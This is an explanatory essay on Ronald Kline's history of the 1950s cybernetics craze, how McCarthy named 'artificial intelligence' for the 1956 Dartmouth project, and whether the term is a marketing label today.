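# Ronald Kline's history of cybernetics and what it implies for claims about AI today

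## Kline's account of the cybernetics craze of the 1950s

In 1948 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the name "cybernetics" to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. For about ten years, American scientists, foundations and news magazines expected a great deal from it, but by the end of the 1960s most engineers and scientists had stopped using the word. Ronald R. Kline, a historian of technology at Cornell University, has written the most detailed history of its rise and decline. People who argue over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is overhyped today often turn to history of this kind.

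Kline trained as an electrical engineer at Kansas State University before taking a doctorate in the history of science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Harry E. Bovay Jr.* (2014), a tribute to the engineer his chair is named after, he recalls that he had only recently joined Cornell's engineering college in 1988. According to the publisher's biography *Ronald Kline* (Plunkett Lake Press), he holds the chair jointly in engineering and in science and technology studies, and in 2016 the Society for the History of Technology gave him its highest honour, the Leonardo da Vinci Medal. He wrote about the origin of the name "artificial intelligence" in a 2011 article on the Dartmouth project, the 1956 summer study whose organisers put the name into use. His larger work is *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* (2015).

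Kline spent most of fifteen years on the book. He wanted to explain "why we came to believe that we live in an information age", a line Thomas Swann quotes in his review for scholars of organisation, *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution*. Kline's answer, roughly, is that cybernetics and the related field of information theory supplied much of the language in which Americans first learned about computers. The word "information" then remained popular after the science that had helped to popularise it had faded.

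### Feedback, cybernetics and information theory

Feedback means using the result of an action to correct the next one. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting and turns on the furnace if the room is too cold. Once the room has warmed to that setting, the thermostat turns the furnace off.

Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman. A steersman who sees the bow swing to the left turns the wheel to the right, looks again, and adjusts. Wiener claimed that steersmen, thermostats and living cells all do the same kind of thing, and that one science could therefore cover all of them.

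In 1942, Wiener was chasing one spotlight with another in a darkened MIT classroom, trying to work out the mathematics of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books review *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline*. The gun had to aim at where the plane would be, even as the pilot dodged. Wiener never got the prediction to work well enough, but he drew a general lesson from the attempt with the engineer Julian Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", the paper they wrote together, acknowledges that animals and machines are made of very different materials, but argues that they differ only in arrangement when described purely by how they take in signals and respond to them.

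Other people soon defined the field in their own ways. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called it a study of ways of behaving, and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called it a study of form and pattern, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*. These definitions were so loose that people could easily call their work cybernetics, and others had little basis for objecting.

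Information theory had a much tighter definition. Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Laboratories, published it in 1948 as "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". He wanted to know how much a telephone line or radio link can carry, and for that purpose he measured information as the uncertainty about which message a source will choose. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the information per message, in bits, is

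H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin gives exactly one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin gives none, because the result is already known. With efficient coding, a thousand tosses of the lopsided coin fit into roughly 470 binary digits, and an engineer can size the channel accordingly. The formula gives the same number whatever the toss decides, from who kicks off a game to whether to declare war.

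Wiener had independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics as Shannon, but for a different purpose. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* (2017), David Auerbach's review for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, highlights Kline's contrast between them: Shannon encoded signals to get them through noise, while Wiener filtered signals out of noise to predict how they would continue. Shannon disliked talking about uses of his theory outside engineering, and even thought "information" was the wrong word for his quantity, though he never found a better one. Wiener spoke more broadly, saying that the industrial revolution of the nineteenth century had run on the transmission of energy and that of the twentieth would run on the transmission of information. Kline credits this comparison with preparing the ground for the later phrase "information age".

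### How the craze grew

Wiener's *Cybernetics, or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* (1948) was an unlikely best-seller, full of difficult mathematics and misprints that remained until the second edition of 1961. The American edition went through at least five printings in 1948, according to History of Information's *Norbert Wiener Issues "Cybernetics", the First Widely Distributed Book on Electronic Computing*. The book had sold more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949, according to *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, the engineer Karl Stephan's 2016 review of Kline. Kline attributes part of these sales to what he calls the "Hawking effect", after Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, which far more people bought than read. The sales are therefore better evidence that people were curious about cybernetics than that they understood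 it.

Reviews helped. *In Man's Image*, published in Time on 27 December 1948, said that the book had set bells jangling in a dozen sciences and that thousands of people were trying to get through it.

By then a small group of scholars had been meeting for two years. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation hosted ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, all but one in New York, on circular causation and feedback in living and social systems. The guests included Wiener, Shannon, the mathematician John von Neumann, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Bateson. They adopted "cybernetics" as the name for their common subject only after Wiener's book came out. They still disagreed about much else. At the 1950 meeting, some participants objected that "analog" and "digital" were vague and not even proper opposites. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider ended one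 such quarrel by proposing that everyone use the words as best they could. Kline returned to the complaint in a 2017 seminar at Cambridge, *The Disunity of Cybernetics and the Digital*.

The general public learned about cybernetics through computers. Journalists used it to explain large new machines that few people had seen, which New Books Network's *Ronald R. Kline, "The Cybernetics Moment"* lists among Kline's main findings. Time commissioned its cover of 23 January 1950 from Boris Artzybasheff, an illustrator known for giving machines human features. According to History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III*, he drew the Mark III, a computer built by Harvard for the US Navy, as a naval officer above the caption "Can Man Build a Superman?" The article inside, *The Thinking Machine*, used the heading "Cybernetics Shock" and named Wiener's book as one of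 the first tremors.

The Time article is typical of the coverage, though it was less credulous than the magazine's cover. Wiener told Time that computers could suffer something like psychosis when stray memories spread through their circuits, and that operators could cure it by rest, electric shock or disconnecting a part. Howard Aiken, who ran Harvard's computing laboratory, thought machines showed, in rudimentary form, every attribute of human thought except imagination. Time reported that many of Wiener's colleagues accused him of sensationalism. The young engineers in Aiken's laboratory joked that they held the machine responsible, like a person, when it went wrong, but called it a tool built by clever humans when it went right.

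Kline cites Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* and Bernard Wolfe's *Limbo* as books that drew on cybernetics, and booksellers advertised such fiction alongside Wiener's own work. L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, used Wiener's name to promote his Dianetics movement until Wiener had a lawyer demand that he stop. Shannon, however, thought well of Hubbard and introduced him to McCulloch.

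### Automatic factories and lost jobs

Much of the excitement was fear, and Wiener supplied a good part of it himself. He argued in *Cybernetics* that machines had already devalued the human arm and would now devalue the human brain, at least for routine decisions. Time quoted him as saying that a person of mediocre ability would then have "nothing to sell that is worth anyone's money to buy". By 1950 he was predicting that factories would soon be fully automatic, with artificial brains ordering and inspecting the raw materials, routing them through the plant and paying the bills. In August of that year the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* ran his prediction that the new machines, with unwitting help from Moscow, might bring the United States a "decade or more of ruin and despair" (reprinted on the website Afflictor).

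The people building the machines disagreed. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950), they expected to create hundreds of thousands of jobs, just as the first industrial revolution eventually had. Wiener still took his warning to trade union leaders and to a Manhattan dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. By then, according to Time's *Come the Revolution*, many businessmen agreed that the revolution he described had begun. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), written for general readers, he protested against treating factory workers as machine parts.

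Stephan judges that the automated factories did arrive, but more slowly than Wiener expected and without the huge bursts of unemployment. Wiener did not concede the point, and in the preface to a late book he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". He was right about the direction of the technology but not about its speed. The decade of ruin depended on that speed, since an economy has more chance to absorb a change that takes thirty years than one that takes five.

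According to Stephan, Kline argues that the word "cybernetics" caught on as much because it gave a name to this public unease about technology as because scientists had found an important new field.

### Foundation money and the social sciences

The craze also had financial backing from the Macy and Rockefeller Foundations. Warren Weaver, a mathematician and one of the Rockefeller Foundation's directors, funded work that applied information theory to translating languages. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, and military agencies were funding a large share of American research. From Kline's evidence, Stephan concludes that grant proposals mentioning cybernetics were strongly favoured in the 1950s, and he compares research funding to fashion in clothes. A researcher in a field such as urban planning had a practical reason to describe a project in terms of feedback, whether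 or not the mathematics helped.

Social scientists also took up the ideas with conviction, including Karl Deutsch in political science, George Miller in psychology and Herbert Simon in the study of management. Cybernetics gave them a respectable way to talk about purpose. They could describe a government or a firm as pursuing a goal the way a thermostat does, by measuring how far it was from the goal and adjusting.

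Wiener doubted from the start that social science had long enough runs of consistent data for his theory of prediction. The theory estimates the next value of a signal from the statistics of its past, so it needs a long record made under steady conditions. An engineer can collect such a record from an electrical circuit, but an economist cannot get one from a few decades of annual figures, particularly when a war or a new law has changed the economy during that time. In the archives, Kline found a 1954 letter from Wiener to Simon and a colleague, Charles Holt, that bluntly dismissed their economic work.

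Swann infers from Kline's material that Wiener objected to social scientists using the mathematics of cybernetics, but not its principles. Wiener told Deutsch in a letter that social systems and machines followed the "same grammar" of communication. Readers might understandably take that sentence as permission for the kind of work that Wiener dismissed elsewhere.

Shannon made his warning public in 1956 in "The Bandwagon", a one-page editorial in the information theory journal of the Institute of Radio Engineers. He wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments" and was not necessarily relevant to psychology, economics or the other social sciences. In a passage that Noll quotes in *Claude E. Shannon*, he said the subject had been "sold, if not oversold". He thought some of its popularity came from its closeness to fashionable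 fields, including cybernetics. Kline borrowed the bandwagon image for the title of his fourth chapter, "The Information Bandwagon", which follows one called "The Cybernetics Craze".

### Why the name lost its standing

By the late 1950s, people close to the movement were saying that its results were disappointing. The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who had built some of its best-known robots, complained that cybernetic theorems hardly ever predicted a new effect or explained a puzzling one. Mead thought the field was losing its reputation as a quantitative science. Attempts to apply it in biology and sociology had fallen short of their promise.

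Government money kept cybernetics going for a while. Soviet officials had first condemned it as a "bourgeois science" and then adopted it. The Central Intelligence Agency, worried about falling behind, helped set up the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964. Wiener, who had refused military funding since the war, died the same year.

Kline gives several reasons for the decline of cybernetics, and his reviewers each stress different ones. Swann lists its failure to become a quantitative science, the bad image it got from science fiction, Wiener's position as a political outsider, and the growing appeal of talk about an "information society". The Los Angeles Review of Books reviewer adds that cybernetics declined partly because of its own success, since nobody needed a special science to use "feedback" and "information" once they had become ordinary words. Auerbach reads Kline as saying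 that the founders died and a younger generation cared less, while AI replaced cybernetics within computer science.

These reasons are not equally strong. Science fiction cannot have done the damage alone, because AI had the same robots in the same novels and kept its name. Overselling cannot have done it alone either, since by Shannon's own testimony information theory was also oversold, and it remained a healthy field. Information theory had theorems that engineers needed every day, regardless of press coverage. Auerbach makes much the same argument when he calls information theory a technical framework and cybernetics a looser programme, tied to no particular equations. On that reading, Walter's complaint is the strongest of the reasons.

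Only the name declined. Engineers kept developing the theory of feedback control and applying it to increasingly complicated systems, but they stopped calling it cybernetics. Computing grew enormously. "Information" became the most successful term, but it lost the precise sense that Shannon had given it, and Kline notes that it had at least thirty-nine meanings by 1972. When the sociologist Daniel Bell wrote about the information society in the 1970s, he meant data processing in the broadest sense, and in 1982 the British government under Margaret Thatcher held an "Information Technology Year". Wiener's word survived in everyday English as the prefix "cyber".

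A second version of cybernetics, which counted the observer as part of the system under study, survived among some social scientists and in the counterculture around Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*. Kline describes it as marginal today.

### Objections to Kline's history

Reviewers admired the archival work almost without exception. Their complaints are mostly about what Kline left out and how far he took his conclusions.

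Stephan finds the story hard to follow because Kline has to move back and forth in time as he takes up each discipline. He also concludes that research funded as part of a fad can still do some good, a milder judgment than the word "craze" suggests. Swann regrets that the book focuses on America, mentioning the British management theorist Stafford Beer only once, and that it lacks the theoretical argument he finds in books such as Andrew Pickering's *The Cybernetic Brain* (2010). Moritz Ingwersen, reviewing *The Cybernetics Moment* for the British Society for Literature and Science, thinks the word "marginal" understates the importance of later cybernetics, which has been productive in the humanities in continental Europe.

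A more serious difficulty concerns the meaning of "information". Kline argues that Shannon's technical sense gave way at some point to the everyday one, information as data that a machine stores and handles. But Swann points out that Kline's own evidence shows the computer scientist Edmund Berkeley talking about "storing information" in the late 1940s, when Wiener and Shannon were publishing. The two senses seem to have developed together, with the looser one gaining prestige from the mathematics, rather than a good concept having decayed. In *The Cybernetics Moment, or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age*, Benjamin Peters raises a related doubt about Kline's view that present-day talk about information is poorer than the talk of the 1950s. Peters objects that Kline never shows this in detail, and that a later historian might find as much in our conversations as Kline found in Wiener's.

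Auerbach makes the opposite objection, that Kline underrates how much of cybernetics survives. He says its ideas are everywhere in machine learning and robotics, and he faults Kline for ignoring complexity theory, which he considers its closest successor. After a program based on neural networks had beaten top players at the board game Go, he even claimed that Wiener had been right to see minds as creatures with bodies in an environment, rather than as abstract reasoners, as his rivals did. The Go program supports only part of this claim, because it did learn from feedback, by adjusting itself to results, but it had no body and its only environment was a board.

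### Kline's public statements

Kline discussed the book with Michael McGovern of the New Books Network in July 2016. The published summary of their conversation covers feedback in the social sciences, how the media explained computers, and whether "information age" is a coherent term, but does not mention AI. At the Cambridge seminar in April 2017, Kline spoke about the many competing versions of cybernetics and a book he was writing on the history of digitalisation. His da Vinci Medal address, which the bibliography IsisCB lists as "Humans and Machines", appeared in *Technology and Culture* that July. Kline appears to have made no public statement about the AI systems that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022, so writers who use his history to judge those systems are giving their own views.

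## How artificial intelligence got its name in 1955 and 1956

While magazines were still explaining computers in terms of cybernetics, a few younger researchers wanted another name for their work on thinking machines. Kline describes this in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), an article for the IEEE's journal on the history of computing. John McCarthy, the mathematician who chose "artificial intelligence", gave two reasons for the name. He said he wanted to get away from automata studies, and he gave this reason earlier and more often than his other one, which was to get away from Wiener. People who retell the story tend to leave out automata studies and often say that the founders of AI were simply avoiding Wiener.

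### Shannon's modest title

An automaton, in the mathematical sense, is an abstract machine that moves from one internal state to another by fixed rules. A turnstile works like a simple one because a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. McCarthy spent the summer of 1952 in Shannon's group at Bell Laboratories, and the two began writing to researchers to ask for papers on such machines. The collection came out in 1956 as *Automata Studies*.

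McCarthy had wanted a bolder title for the book. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that Shannon did not want to seem arrogant and ruled out any phrase suggesting machine intelligence. This was in character for Shannon, who publicly warned against overselling information theory the year the book appeared. McCarthy accepted the milder title, then found many of the papers "pedestrian".

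Pamela McCorduck interviewed McCarthy for her history *Machines Who Think*, which Artzi (2025) quotes at length in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*. She reports that most contributors wrote about automata in the narrowest sense, not about language or playing games, which increasingly interested McCarthy. He felt he had learned that a sober title brought in sober papers, and that his next project needed a title that stated its aim.

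### The proposal and the money

McCarthy approached the Rockefeller Foundation about a summer seminar in February 1955. In June he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Her account draws on the foundation's file and the notes of two participants, Ray Solomonoff and Trenchard More. Two more organisers then joined: Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Marvin Minsky, a Harvard fellow who had built a machine to simulate learning by nerve cells.

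In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months working at Dartmouth College, where McCarthy taught. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They expected to make a significant advance on one or more of their problems in a summer. Nobody has found an earlier use of "artificial intelligence", though McCarthy vaguely remembered having seen or heard the term before.

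McCarthy recalled asking for $15,000 and getting $7,500. The proposal's total is $13,500, although the items the organisers listed add up to only $13,000. The Rockefeller Archive Center also gives $13,500 for the request. An error of $1,500 after thirty years is small, but it matters because McCarthy's explanation of the name comes from the same few pages of memories. He warned readers that he had not looked at any documents and that the job needed a historian.

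The foundation, which had helped pay for Wiener's work with Rosenblueth in the 1940s, was cautious about the new proposal. Weaver, still one of its directors, gave it only restrained support and left the decision to Morison. In November 1955 Morison offered money for five weeks instead of two months. He called the grant "a modest gamble" on a new field of "mathematical models for thought", a description that does not use McCarthy's new name. If McCarthy chose the name to impress the foundation, it did not work very well, because he got only a little over half of what he had asked for.

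### What the organisers wanted to study

The proposal lists seven topics:

1. Automatic computers: how to write programs that make full use of existing machines.
2. Language: how to program a computer to use one.
3. Neuron nets: how to arrange simulated nerve cells so that they form concepts.
4. The size of a calculation: how to measure complexity, so that a machine need not try every possible answer in turn.
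5. Self-improvement: how a machine might make itself better.
6. Abstractions: how a machine might form them from sensory and other data.
7. Randomness and creativity: whether creative thinking is competent thinking with some well-guided chance added.

The third topic is what people now call neural networks, systems of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. The organisers said researchers had already done considerable work on them. The researchers they named included McCulloch, who had chaired the Macy conferences on cybernetics.

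Each organiser also described the research he planned to do. Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain, including networks in which information travels in closed loops, which Wiener's followers would have recognised as feedback. Minsky planned a machine that would learn how its own movements changed what it sensed. It would gradually build an internal model of its surroundings and could then test solutions in that model before acting. Rochester wanted a program that showed originality. He had been simulating nerve cells on IBM's computers, but thought too little was known about how neurons solve problems for this approach to succeed yet.

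McCarthy's plan was the least like cybernetics. He wrote that applying trial and error directly to sensing and moving would not produce very complicated behaviour. The machine would have to work at a higher level, making and testing conjectures, and for that it would need something like a language.

Much of the programme, then, was older than its name, though its emphasis on programming was newer. Cyberneticians typically built special devices to demonstrate their theories of the brain, but the proposal treats the general-purpose digital computer as the machine to use and says that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs for it.

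### The summer of 1956

The meeting ran from about 18 June to 17 August. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout, and three to eight people came on a typical day. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy partly blames the small grant, but mainly the fact that everyone arrived with a research agenda and kept to it. On 7 August he tried to interest the group in working together on chess. Minsky was strongly against it, and the group never found a joint project.

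McCulloch and other cyberneticians took part, including Bigelow, Wiener's co-author on the wartime paper about purpose. Ashby spoke on 23 July about his homeostat, a machine with four linked units that kept changing its own connections until it reached a stable state. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, the homeostat had no memory of earlier solutions, so it took as long to relearn a task as to learn it the first time. The time it needed also grew exponentially with the number of units, as More noted. McCarthy thought the only real problem was how to speed up this kind of search. Ashby agreed, though by Solomonoff's account he had fewer ideas about how to do it.

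Participants also argued about the name. The historian Margaret Boden, whom Artzi also quotes, lists the alternatives as cybernetics, automata studies, machine intelligence and complex information processing. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were writing programs to reproduce human reasoning, preferred "complex information processing", which describes what such a program does without claiming that it is intelligent. Manion's *Machine Intelligence is not Artificial* reports that Newell classified his own "information processing group" separately from both artificial intelligence and cybernetics.

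Newell and Simon kept their own name for the field for some years. A 1958 symposium in Britain used "Mechanization of Thought Processes". McCarthy later remarked that the organisations that held out longest against "artificial intelligence" contributed little to the subject. But he also called Newell and Simon the stars of the Dartmouth meeting, which is hard to reconcile with that remark.

### McCarthy's two explanations

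The main evidence for why McCarthy chose the name is his own account, and he gave two reasons. One was his disappointment with *Automata Studies*. He said in 1987, and again in 2006, that he had wanted to "nail the flag to the mast", as a ship's crew does to show it will never surrender. McCorduck's book, first published in 1979, already contained essentially the same explanation.

McCarthy gave the other reason, which concerned Wiener, in a hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of essays on the field by philosophers and social scientists. He wrote that "one of the reasons" for the new term was to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. An early draft of the review has a file date of July 1988, and the remark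 is in the draft of June 1989. The 2000 date on the web copy is when someone converted the file.

Some popular accounts, such as Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI*, present the name as a trick to hold a conference without Wiener turning up. McCarthy did not say that. The organisers sent out the invitations themselves, so they could leave Wiener out whatever they called the meeting. Trenchard More put Wiener's name near the end of a list that mixed people who attended with people somebody had suggested. Ray Solomonoff's list of those who came does not include him.

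The documents from 1955 and 1956 better support the first explanation. The proposal does not say why McCarthy chose the name, but it mentions that he and Shannon were editing a volume on "The Theory of Automata", so the timing fits. It mentions neither cybernetics nor Wiener. McCarthy may have been avoiding them, or he may just have seen no need to mention them.

His research plan is better evidence for part of the second explanation. His doubts about applying trial and error directly to sensing and moving are close to his later complaint about feedback, so he probably did disagree with cybernetics on scientific grounds at the time. The personal reason, that he did not want Wiener as a guru, rests on a sentence he wrote more than thirty years later. Both explanations can be true, as "one of the reasons" implies. Grace Solomonoff, citing a later history, adds that he chose the term partly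 for its neutrality, which seems at odds with describing it as a flag nailed to a mast.

### What Kline found in the archives

Kline did the kind of work McCarthy had said the subject needed, using unpublished archives to study the origins of the Dartmouth meeting and what he calls in his abstract the "complex relationships" between cybernetics, automata studies and AI. Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop* cites his article for letters in the Rockefeller Foundation's files from 1955, when McCarthy was trying to raise money for the meeting.

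Grace Solomonoff appears to rely on Kline for her account of what changed afterwards. She says the meeting introduced symbolic processing, which replaced the brain modelling that people associated with cybernetics, and that Minsky changed his approach after that summer. The main break in the research therefore came after the naming. In August 1955, McCarthy's new name covered a mixed collection of projects, several of which a cybernetician could have proposed.

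### How symbolic AI came to lead

Symbolic AI means programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw brought the best early example to Dartmouth, a program called the Logic Theorist that proved theorems in logic. It treated a proof as a path through a branching tree of possible steps. If there are ten choices at every step, six steps give a million paths, so the program used rules of thumb to drop the unpromising ones. According to Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007), the three had finished simulating the program by hand in December 1955, and a computer printed its first proof in August 1956.

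This gave Newell and Simon an advantage over most of the others. McCarthy recalled that only they and Arthur Samuel, who had written a program to play checkers, had results from computer programs, while he and Minsky had theories.

Minsky later said that Ray Solomonoff's ideas about prediction with symbols had completely replaced his older approach of making neural networks learn. Cordeschi's research suggests that Minsky's doubts began earlier. At a symposium on brain-like machines in March 1955, five months before the proposal, he told McCulloch that he was sceptical of models that spread a memory across many units.

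Funding and academic jobs then strengthened the symbolic side. Licklider, another veteran of the Macy conferences, took charge of computing research at the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency and funded AI research as part of it. McCarthy said the agency hardly consulted established scientists, who he thought would have held the field back. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres of AI research, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon, according to *Conjoined Twins*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM that cites Kline's book. All four were among the eleven people who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, in its first decade. Newell said that people who worked on "continuous" systems, such as neural networks, ended up in electrical engineering departments, while the AI people went to computer science.

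In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which showed mathematically what a simple kind of neural network could not do. *Conclusion*, from the Open University's teaching material on the subject, lists the book among the reasons symbolic AI overtook cybernetics. It also suggests that computers of the time may have been too weak for cybernetic systems, and that cyberneticians cared more about understanding minds than about building useful machines. *Perceptrons* cannot have started the shift, because by then the symbolic researchers had their laboratories and Minsky had long since moved to symbolic AI. But citation studies do show neural network research ahead of symbolic work into the early 1960s and far behind it in the 1970s and 1980s.

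### Was AI a rebranding of cybernetics?

The description fits parts of the 1955 proposal quite well. The proposal covered neural networks, models of the brain and closed loops of information, and its organisers welcomed several of Wiener's associates. Communications of the ACM calls AI a "brand" that took in existing research from cybernetics and automata studies, and that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. Cybernetics had begun similarly. Von Neumann and others had wanted to start a "Teleological Society" to study purpose in animals and machines, and according to the column, supporters later rebranded that effort as cybernetics.

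"Rebranding" is a fair description of some of the topics on McCarthy's list, but it describes the field that grew out of it poorly, because a rebranding normally changes only a product's name. McCarthy was reacting mainly to automata studies, and he disagreed with cyberneticians about method. Newell and Simon were already writing programs before they came to Dartmouth. Cybernetics also continued under its own name, with a new American society in 1964. During the 1960s, the leaders of AI pushed out much of what they had inherited from cybernetics.

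Kline's abstract does not use the word "rebranding". Its phrase "complex relationships" suggests something more complicated than a change of label, and the abstract also includes automata studies, which "rebranding of cybernetics" leaves out.

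## The argument that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing label

People who call AI a rebranding of cybernetics are talking about the 1950s. Several critics of today's AI industry go further and say that "artificial intelligence" has always been a sales term rather than the name of a particular technology.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry for an Oxford encyclopedia, argues that the name was marketing from its first use. She writes that McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a mixed set of problems that would appeal to their funder and distance their work from Wiener's. She had been blunter in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Bender and Hanna say that companies use the phrase when they will profit from making people think a product resembles a human. They point out that calculators beat everyone at arithmetic,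 but nobody sells them as AI. Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal also treats the term as a marketing tool that distracts people from the power of technology companies, according to The New Institute's *Meredith Whittaker on AI, Tech Power and Surveillance*.

Thomas Haigh, the historian who wrote the *Communications of the ACM* column on AI's early years, agrees that AI is a brand but does not mean it as an insult. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the slides for a 2023 talk, he says that every academic discipline is a brand in a sense, and that AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers. Haigh thinks the AI brand also marked out territory, much as a cattle brand shows ownership. Eight people wrote the seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all of them had degrees from MIT or Stanford.

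The critics' argument combines three claims: that the founders chose the name to attract money, that it groups dissimilar things together, and that it makes people overestimate machines. Each needs its own evidence, because a reader could accept any one without the others.

### Was the name chosen for money?

The best evidence for this argument would be a letter or draft from 1955 in which an organiser compared possible titles by how a foundation might react to them. Bender cites only the funding proposal, which does not explain its title. Yoav Artzi looked for something interesting, "maybe even nefarious", in the term's origin, but found only conventional academic marketing and the marking of territory, and no clever grant writing.

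His finding fits what McCarthy remembered. After *Automata Studies*, McCarthy wanted a bolder title mainly to reach other researchers. The title was marketing in the sense that any conference title is, and we can infer little from that about whether the founders misled anyone.

Bender and Hanna also say the founders courted a defence establishment anxious to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. This describes the 1960s well, when the Pentagon's research agency paid for much of the field, but the 1955 funding request went to a private foundation. They also write in their book that McCarthy was looking for a way to exclude Wiener because of personal differences. In her later entry, Bender mentions only distance from the work of Wiener and his colleagues. This is closer to McCarthy's own explanation, which was partly scientific.

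The evidence for a commercial motive is much better for the name's return in the 2010s than for its choice in 1955. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), Haigh observes that the computer industry usually invents new names to make old ideas seem exciting, but with AI it attached an old name to new technology. Neural network researchers had for years called their work "machine learning" or "deep learning", partly because they associated AI with failed ideas. Haigh thinks they took the old name back because the public already knew it from films and novels, whereas "large language model" sounds technical. Artzi, following an essay by the historian Stephanie Dick, adds that the label reached machine learning from outside, through funding programmes and public communication.

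### Who uses Kline's work

Kline studied the naming of AI in the archives, but the people who call the name a marketing label make little use of his work. Bender does not include him in her many references. In the main text of their book, Bender and Hanna introduce the Dartmouth story simply as "the most commonly told narrative". Artzi relies on Boden and McCorduck. Haigh cites *The Cybernetics Moment* in Communications of the ACM, but only on the Macy conferences, and he leaves Kline out of his later column about the name's return.

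Dick's essay is an exception because it cites both Kline's article and his book. She uses them to show that the founders drew on cybernetics and systems engineering for their assumption that thinking could be separated from the brain and reproduced in another material. In 2026, BBC Radio 4 put *The Cybernetics Moment* on the reading list for its *In Our Time* episode on cybernetics. So most of these writers and broadcasters treat Kline as an authority on cybernetics rather than on the name "artificial intelligence".

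Kline's work therefore does not support the marketing argument, and people who make that argument might change it if they read him. The title of his article includes automata studies, which was McCarthy's main explanation for the name. Neither Bender's entry nor the book's account of Dartmouth mentions automata studies.

### One name for many technologies

Bender says people now use "AI" for many kinds of programs, including those that predict protein shapes, play chess or Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, or produce text and images. She says these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, even if some share components. When a company puts them under one name, customers may imagine a single thing that can learn anything. Bender and Hanna worry that someone impressed by a chatbot will then accept an automated decision about who gets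 social benefits because they assume the same intelligence is behind both.

The history of the term supports this argument. Haigh said in a Vienna talk that the AI brand had covered a "rotating cast of technologies", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, IWM's summary of the talk. The leading textbooks had dropped neural networks altogether by the early 1980s, but today "AI" usually means neural networks.

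Even within a single period, whether work was called AI depended a good deal on who did it. In 1968 a team programming a robot called Shakey published A*, a method for finding the shortest route, and its inventors became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method, but he had no connection with the field and nobody called his work AI. According to Communications of the ACM, later programs for proving theorems far outdid Newell and Simon's, but their makers did not claim to imitate human thought and did not call their work AI.

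The claim is weaker when applied to AI today. Garrison Lovely replies to the critics in Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), an excerpt from his book on the AI industry. He accepts that companies misuse the term, but argues that since about 2012 one approach, deep learning, has driven progress in almost every area of AI. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, trained on large numbers of examples. Lovely thinks this shared method makes AI a coherent subject in a way it was not before.

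Bender's examples partly support Lovely. The systems she cites for protein shapes, Go, face matching and text generation all use deep neural networks. For transcription she cites a 1952 paper on recognising spoken digits, and for translation a 1993 statistical method, but developers have since moved both tasks to neural networks. Her statement that every system is built for one purpose no longer holds, because a general-purpose model such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can translate a letter, write a program and explain a photograph.

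The critics are still right that a buyer who hears only that a product "uses AI" learns almost nothing about how it works or how often it fails. The term covers a shop's recommendation system and a police force's face-matching software as well as ChatGPT. Bender and Hanna suspect that some products sold as AI are fancy wrappers around spreadsheets.

### Does the word make people overestimate machines?

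Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same program, calling it "artificial intelligence" for one and "text prediction" for the other, and comparing how much each group trusted it. Bender and Haigh rely on examples instead.

One of Haigh's examples in Communications of the ACM is Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who filed a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Haigh thinks the AI label leads customers to expect the computers of science fiction, which get their facts right. That is plausible, but ChatGPT also gave Schwartz confident prose and well-formatted references, and he might have trusted those whatever the technology was called.

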